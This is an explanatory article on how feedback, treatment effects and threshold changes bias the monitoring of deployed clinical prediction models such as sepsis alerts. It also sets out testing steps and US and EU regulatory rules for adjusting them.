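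*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detailed record of model outputs helped an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, find problems with BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission. The record covered 212 admissions and showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention. The team stopped sending those alarms to physicians, a lasting adjustment that needed no retraining.

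Clinicians' complaints had not revealed the second problem, which was that the model had partly learned to treat a recent lactate test as a sign that doctors were worried. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. At the bedside, a falling score made it look as if the patient was improving. The effect had appeared smaller in evaluations before deployment because they excluded times when key measurements were missing.

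A hospital can look for missed cases by reviewing patients who had no alert, but a simple random sample is inefficient. A sample of 100 from the 865 such patients on the invented ward would contain about one with sepsis on average, and would have a 29% chance of containing none. The hospital can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose 150 of these patients have scores just below the threshold, and seven of the ten missed cases are among them. The hospital reviews a random 75 of the 150 and a random 65 of the other 715. Each case found in the first group then counts as two, because half the group was reviewed, and each case found in the second counts as 11, because one in 11 was reviewed. On average, this gives the correct total of ten.

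A single review can still give an estimate far from the true number. The second sample would include none of the three missed cases in its group about three times in four, and if it included one, that patient would add 11 to the estimate. The method also requires that every patient had a known chance of selection and that reviewers can recognise sepsis from the record.

That last assumption is doubtful if patients without alerts have fewer tests. In Bern, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's deterioration could have caused both the alarm and the test. But if alarms do prompt testing, doctors will confirm more illness where the model predicts it. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how errors can perpetuate themselves when some cases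 are more likely than others to be diagnosed.

### Who responds to the alerts

The alerts that receive feedback may also be unrepresentative. Suppose clinicians on the invented ward respond to 60% of the 95 false alerts and 20% of the 40 correct ones. The hospital receives 57 reports of false alerts and eight of correct ones, so the positive predictive value appears to be 12% (8 of 65) when it is 30% (40 of 135).

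*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital pilot in which users added a comment to 13 of 22 negative ratings (59%) and five of 25 positive ones (20%). These response rates are invented but plausible. Noori and colleagues also report that, for 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about those with the most severe disease, even though they more often judged these alerts to be right.

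If the hospital knew the response rates for false and correct alerts, it could correct the estimate by dividing each count by its response rate, which gives 57 / 0.6 = 95 false alerts and 8 / 0.2 = 40 correct ones. But it can know those rates only if it knows which unanswered alerts were correct. In practice, an analyst estimates the probability of a response from recorded facts such as the ward, the shift and the predicted risk. This works if, among alerts with the same recorded facts, clinicians respond equally often to correct and false ones. An analyst who knew only that 65 of the 135 alerts had a response would give all 65 the same weight and still calculate that 12% were correct.

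Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. The resulting error can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a language model used outside medicine whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

A hospital that follows up the alerts nobody answered doesn't have to guess why they went unanswered. The invented ward has 70 of these, of which 32 were correct. If reviewers examined a random half, they would find about 16 correct alerts. Doubling that to cover all 70 and adding the eight correct alerts that clinicians reported gives about 40 of 135, which matches the true figure. The hospital would review only 35 alerts, but the result would still depend on the reviewers' judgement.

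Unless it is checked, a lasting adjustment can apply the views of a few people to everyone. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback. The researchers trained a second model to predict, before the language model answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Its AUROC was 0.719 over four and a half months of later feedback. A hospital could use it to withhold answers that users would probably reject, without retraining the language model. But it predicts rejection by the kind of user who gives feedback, and the researchers could not establish how those users differ from the rest.

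### Treatment that hides a correct prediction

Confirmed outcomes don't depend on which clinicians respond, but a correct alert can look false if treatment works. If early antibiotics prevent organ dysfunction in ten of the 40 patients with correct alerts, the records will show sepsis in 22% of the patients with alerts instead of 30%. The model then appears to overstate risk, and the apparent error grows as treatment improves. A hospital that lowered the scores in response would lose some of the alerts that had prevented harm.

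A model's alerts can prompt extra treatment, but the model estimates what would happen without it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS. The paper interprets the TREWS score as the probability of septic shock under standard care alone, but the alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner.

Leaving treated patients out of the analysis does not solve this, because they differ from untreated patients. Another common remedy is to give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that this often fails too, because no such patients exist if a hospital treats everyone above a fixed threshold. Pausing the treatment or assigning it at random would solve the problem. In a randomised trial, the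 untreated group gives an unbiased measure of the model's performance.

The three researchers also show how to use the treated group. They estimate each treated patient's probability of the outcome without treatment and how much treatment changed it, then reweight the group to match what would have happened without treatment. In their tests, this method selected the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone. Averaging results from both groups can select the wrong model. Effective treatment prevents most events among the patients who benefit most, so a model that gives those patients the highest scores can look worse than one that gives them low scores.

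Few hospitals could withhold sepsis treatment to test a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, and notes that they are hard to arrange for models that predict death or readmission. The alternative is to use ordinary records and adjust for who received treatment. According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), this requires causal assumptions, for instance that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. That assumption may fail when a doctor treats a patient who "looks unwell" but records nothing about it that an analyst could use.

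### Accepted errors that become labels

Clinicians who accept a false output can also make it look true. If doctors on the invented ward accepted 30 of the 95 false alerts and entered a diagnosis of sepsis, the records would show 70 correct alerts out of 135, an apparent positive predictive value of 52%. This error has the opposite effect to successful prevention, so the two could partly cancel out and both go unnoticed.

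Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to simulate an extreme case in which a model predicts which patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The researchers therefore changed the label from "survived" to "died" whenever a doctor in the simulation accepted a false prediction of death. They then updated the model on these labels and reset its threshold to keep the apparent false positive rate at 20%.

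When simulated doctors accepted every prediction, the actual false positive rate on untouched test data rose with repeated updates. In one test the AUROC stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed the rise. A random forest model (one that combines many decision trees) performed worse when updated on the altered labels than when never updated, and best when updated on accurate labels. The false positive rate rose more slowly if the doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Excluding every patient the model had predicted would die from the updates also worked well, almost as well as removing exactly the false labels.

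Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Real doctors do not stop treatment because of one score, and most patients wrongly predicted to die would survive.

### What persists without retraining

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* argues that using feedback without retraining reduces the risk that bad corrections will damage a model. This is true of the model's weights, but lasting adjustments based on the feedback can still repeat the same errors.

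Suppose 900 of 1,000 intensive-care patients would survive with normal treatment, and a fixed model wrongly predicts death for 20% of them (180 people). In the worst case, all 180 receive palliative care and die, leaving 720 recorded survivors. The hospital then resets the threshold so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors (144 people). In the next 1,000 similar patients, the new threshold flags 324 of the 900 who would survive (180 + 144), or 36%. After another round it flags 49%, even though the hospital never retrained the model.

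| Problem with the feedback | If the hospital adjusts nothing | If it resets the threshold or recalibrates | If it stores corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians disagree | Similar patients receive different care | The setting depends on who took part | The output depends on whose case is nearest |
| Patients without alerts get no feedback | Misses continue unnoticed | Thresholds tend to rise | Missed cases never enter the memory |
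| Treatment prevents the event | The model looks worse than it is | Scores fall too far | Correct alerts count as false |
| Accepted errors become labels | The model looks better than it is | False positives can multiply | Errors count as confirmed |

A fixed model can influence its own later scores even without labels. If a BEACON alarm prompts a lactate test, the model soon receives a fresh result, and it partly treats fresh results as a sign of danger. The score of a patient who had no alarm and no test may drift towards a reassuring level. A hospital could look for such effects by showing clinicians the scores for only a random half of patients and comparing what happens to the two groups. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a similar test of whether predictions change outcomes and calculates how many cases it needs.

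### Patients whose clinicians seldom respond

Suppose a surgical ward and a geriatric ward each receive 100 sepsis alerts. On the surgical ward, 20 alerts are correct and doctors give feedback on 60. On the geriatric ward, 50 are correct, but the ward relies on temporary staff, who give feedback on only ten. If the feedback is typical of each ward's alerts, the hospital will be told that 17 of 70 alerts were correct, or 24%, when the true figure across both wards is 35%. If it then raises the alert threshold everywhere, older patients will lose alerts that were correct half the time, because most of the feedback came from the surgical ward.

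*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on post-stratification, a standard remedy that estimates quality within each group and then averages the groups, weighted by their true sizes. Here, post-stratification gives the two wards equal weight and recovers the 35%. But the estimate for the geriatric ward rests on ten responses, five of them positive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, and reweighting the responses does not narrow that interval, because it adds no information about the other 90 alerts.

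Outcomes that a hospital records automatically can reveal problems in groups that produce little feedback. Noori and colleagues examined a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they hardly affected the overall figures. Of these appointments, 42.2% were for women's health, compared with 5.9% of appointments at other times. In Bern, BEACON ranked women's risk of circulatory failure less accurately than men's (AUROC 0.81 compared with 0.87).

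Neither finding shows that a lack of feedback caused the difference, and none of these studies measured whether patients fare worse when their clinicians rarely respond. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* suggests directly asking for more feedback from groups that give little. The hospital could also require a minimum number of reviewed cases from each ward before changing its threshold. Reviewing a random sample of 40 unanswered alerts from the geriatric ward would probably be enough to show that its alerts were right far more often than the surgeons' alerts.

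## Testing, limiting and regulating adjustments

Suppose doctors ask a hospital to raise its sepsis alert threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 because most alerts are false. Their complaints may come mainly from a few wards and don't cover the patients the system missed, so the hospital needs to test the change before it affects every later patient.

### From request to release

The doctor who leads sepsis care first checks whether the threshold is the right thing to change. If many of the false alerts came from one faulty blood-pressure monitor, she would have it repaired. If the alerts were endangering patients, she would switch them off while someone investigated. She finds neither problem, so she passes the request to an analyst.

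Before calculating anything, they agree on what the change must achieve. It must avoid at least five false alerts for each additional missed case, and sensitivity must not fall by more than 20 percentage points in any group of patients. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives manufacturers similar advice. They should set acceptance criteria in advance and, if a modified device fails them, record the failure and hold back the change. They may test again if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the planned change.

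The analyst then applies both thresholds to the records of 10,000 past patients, 500 of whom had sepsis.

| | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 400 | 320 |
| False alerts | 950 | 380 |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 80% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, patients over 85 | 75% (30 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) |

The higher threshold avoids about seven false alerts for each additional missed case, so it meets the first criterion. It fails the second because sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points among patients over 85 (95% confidence interval 18 to 45). Older people can have sepsis without a fever, so the model may underestimate their risk. The analyst proposes keeping the threshold at 0.15 for patients over 85.

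Because she chose this exemption after seeing the results, she has to test it on different patients. If a hospital tried 20 useless changes on the same records, and each had a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look like one. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they reuse test data.

Next, the technical team runs the new settings silently beside the live system for two weeks. Among 400 patients, about 20 would have sepsis, and perhaps three of them would lose a correct alert. That is too few to confirm the earlier results, but the team can check whether the software applies the exemption correctly. The team cannot learn from a silent run how doctors will respond. In Kenya, Penda Health discovered only in live clinics that AI Consult's answers arrived too late to be useful.

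If a safety committee approves the change, the software records the old and new settings, the reason, the evidence and who approved it. It also stores the version of the settings with every score, including scores that raise no alert. If the new threshold later proves too high, staff can find the patients who would have had an alert under the previous threshold.

After release, the team counts alerts every day and each month reviews a random sample of patients who had no alerts. The new threshold expires after six months unless the committee renews it, so that it doesn't stay in force after people have forgotten why the hospital chose it. The committee also decides in advance what would make the hospital return to the old settings.

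The table shows who decides at each step in this example. The FDA's advice is for manufacturers and does not assign these jobs within a hospital.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The doctor who leads sepsis care | Untested |
| Replay on past patients | The analyst | Na and colleagues used test data to measure the effect of Hartford's new thresholds |
| Subgroup checks | The analyst and doctors from the affected wards | Noori and colleagues found problems that overall figures had hidden |
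| Silent running | The technical team | Wong and colleagues ran an old model silently beside its replacement |
| Approval | The safety committee, without those who made the request | Untested |
| Logging | The technical team | A detailed log revealed faults in the BEACON alarms in Bern |
| Monitoring | The analyst | Researchers tested automatic calibration checks on COVID-19 models |
| Expiry | The safety committee | Untested |
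| Rollback | The doctor on duty, if patients are at risk | The FDA asks manufacturers about it, but the benefit is untested |

Even the steps supported by some evidence need more evidence. These studies show that hospitals and researchers can carry out the steps and sometimes find faults by doing so, but none compared patients' outcomes with and without these steps.

### Why the original validation is not enough

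Raising the threshold makes part of the original validation out of date. The system was validated with an alert threshold of 0.15, at which it found 80% of sepsis cases. The AUROC still applies, but the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value do not.

Moderation leaves only the model's weights unchanged, although *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* presents it as a way to guide a system while preserving "the stability of validated models". A correction memory, for example, can change how the system ranks patients, so even the original AUROC may no longer apply.

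A series of small changes can do harm even if each one passes its test. Suppose a hospital accepts any change that lowers sensitivity by no more than two percentage points from the previous version. Five such changes could reduce sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the most recent version.

Changes that are sensible on their own can also interact badly. Suppose an eight-hour snooze ends early if the patient's risk passes 0.50. Later, an analyst finds that the model overstates risk and recalibrates it by halving every patient's predicted odds. When the woman with pneumonia deteriorates during a snooze, her score now rises to 0.43 instead of 0.60, so the snooze continues and she gets no alert.

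Reversing one change on its own can cause similar trouble. If the hospital had lowered its alert threshold from 0.15 to 0.08 to match the recalibrated scores, restoring the old scores without the old threshold would trigger far too many alerts. It is safer to save all the settings as one version and restore them together.

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Ten changes that can each be on or off produce 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan only a limited number of specific changes, test them individually and together, and explain how each affects the others. A hospital should at least test the exact combination it intends to use.

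### Compatibility with what clinicians have learned

A more accurate version of a model can lead to worse decisions if clinicians rely on it in the same way as the old one. Suppose a model classifies 100 patients, 40 surgical and 60 medical. The old version was right about all 40 surgical patients and 40 of the medical ones. One doctor learned this, so she followed the model for surgical patients and used her own judgement for medical patients, where she was right 54 times out of 60. Together they were right about 94 patients.

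The new version is correct for 30 surgical and 56 medical patients, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If nobody tells the doctor that its errors have shifted between the two groups, she will keep following it for surgical patients and judging the medical patients herself. Together they will now be correct for only 84 of the 100 patients.

Compatibility measures estimate how much of the old version's correct behaviour the new one keeps. An earlier measure, backwards trust compatibility, is the share of patients classified correctly by the old version whom the new version also classifies correctly. It depends on the thresholds used to classify patients, so it does not suit a doctor who uses scores to decide whom to see first.

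Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, proposed a measure based on pairs of patients, in which one patient has the outcome and the other does not. A version orders a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the patient with the outcome. Their measure is

rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions order correctly / pairs that the old version orders correctly.

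Here is a small example with invented scores.

| Patient | Sepsis? | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| E | No | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The old version orders four of the six pairs correctly: A above C, D and E, and B above E. The new version orders five correctly, so the AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.83. But it puts E above B, so it keeps only three of the four pairs that the old version had right, and its compatibility is 75%.

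A higher AUROC limits how low compatibility can fall. If the new AUROC is at least as high as the old one, and the old one is above 0.5, the minimum compatibility is (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC. In the example this is also 75%, because the new version's only mistake is on a pair the old version ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues tested whether developers could improve compatibility by training for it. Using the records of 8,577 intensive-care patients, they trained models to predict death in hospital based on the first 48 hours of data. They fitted and tuned an original model on 1,000 patients and its updates on another 5,000, then tested both on the rest. They repeated this 40 times with different random splits.

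For ordinary updates, the researchers trained 150 candidates and chose one using both AUROC and compatibility. They trained other updates with an added penalty for misordering pairs that the original model had ordered correctly. When accuracy and compatibility had equal weight in training and selection, average compatibility was 96.6% with the penalty and 94.7% without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.5). The penalty therefore prevented about a third of the new ordering errors. AUROC was 0.009 lower with the penalty. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so some loss of accuracy is possible.

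The experiment involved no clinicians. Ötles and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what counts as a good value or how the measure relates to clinicians' expectations. Their training method requires retraining the model, but a hospital with a fixed model could still use the measure to compare two versions of a correction memory.

Moving a threshold leaves the scores in the same order, so compatibility by this measure is always 100% and cannot show the effect of the change. Ötles and colleagues suggest that backwards trust compatibility may suit sepsis alerts better, but it can be misleading when few patients have sepsis. When the hospital considered a higher threshold for the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the old setting classified 895 correctly and the new one would have kept 887 of those, a compatibility of 99.1%. Overall accuracy would have risen from 89.5% to 94.4%, but eight of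 the 40 patients with correct alerts would have lost them. Calculating compatibility separately for patients with sepsis gives 80%, a much better warning of this loss for doctors who rely on the alerts.

### Rules in the United States

US rules depend first on whether the software is a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, software for health professionals falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria:

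- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A model that reads skin images fails the first criterion. A sepsis model that uses occasional temperature and blood-pressure readings may pass it, because the FDA generally does not treat such readings alone as a pattern. The fourth criterion is harder for a sepsis alert to meet. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA considers that professionals may be unable to review a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical,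 but it has not explained which decisions qualify. Decisions about sepsis probably do, and the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software as a device in April 2026.

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan for the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a separate submission for each one. The plan also describes the methods for making and testing the changes, and their benefits and risks. The FDA kept this structure when it reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

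In one example from the 2024 text, a manufacturer plans to retrain an intensive-care monitor to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. But if the manufacturer finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins, it needs a new submission to claim that use, because the plan did not include it. Raising a sepsis threshold is also meant to reduce false alarms, but a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 64% would probably exceed any reasonable margin.

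A plan may allow different changes at different hospitals if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. It may also include automatic changes, for which the FDA suggests setting limits in advance. The FDA's guidance is a recommendation, but the underlying law is binding, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of the device or a court order.

### Rules in the European Union

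The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include medical software that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops that remain.

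These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the Act as passed in 2024, regulated products included medical devices.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plan. If a hospital makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the provider's duties.

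The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires an independent certifying organisation to approve changes that could affect the safety, performance or conditions of use of certain higher-risk devices. Under Article 16, anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

### The rules applied to three cases

The table shows how these rules apply to software that counts as a medical device, as if the postponed EU duties were already in force.

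| Case | United States | European Union | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor overrides one alert | Probably ordinary use, so no submission | The system must allow it | Little, unless the software reuses the override |
| A hospital raises the threshold | The manufacturer needs an authorised plan or a new submission if the effect could be significant | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | How far a hospital may move a setting that the manufacturer left adjustable |
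| A correction memory grows | The same test of significance applies to its effect on the device | The rule on feedback loops applies if the system "continues to learn" | Whether storing corrections counts as changing the model or as learning |

Whether a hospital modifies the device by changing its threshold depends largely on what the manufacturer submitted. If the manufacturer tested and documented thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30, a hospital that moves from 0.15 to 0.25 is probably using the device as intended. If the manufacturer tested only 0.15, the hospital may be modifying the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers how manufacturers should plan changes, but does not settle who is responsible when a hospital changes a setting on its own.

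The correction memory is the hardest case to regulate. The FDA describes continuous learning as automatic modification of the AI model, and much of its advice concerns retraining. A correction memory doesn't change the model's weights, so a manufacturer could argue that the model has not changed. But each new entry can change later patients' results, as retraining can. If doctors accept a wrong output and the software stores it as confirmed, the memory can also create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses.

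A manufacturer could make such a memory easier to test by releasing updates in batches. Reviewers would check doctors' new corrections while the live system used a frozen copy of the memory. Once a month, the manufacturer would test a new copy on past patients, compare it with the original and current versions, and release it only if it met the agreed criteria. The manufacturer could also cap the memory's effect, although this would limit useful corrections as much as harmful ones. For example, if stored corrections could change a patient's predicted risk by no more than five percentage points, they could not lower the risk for the woman with pneumonia from 0.22 to below 0.17, so she would still trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.15.
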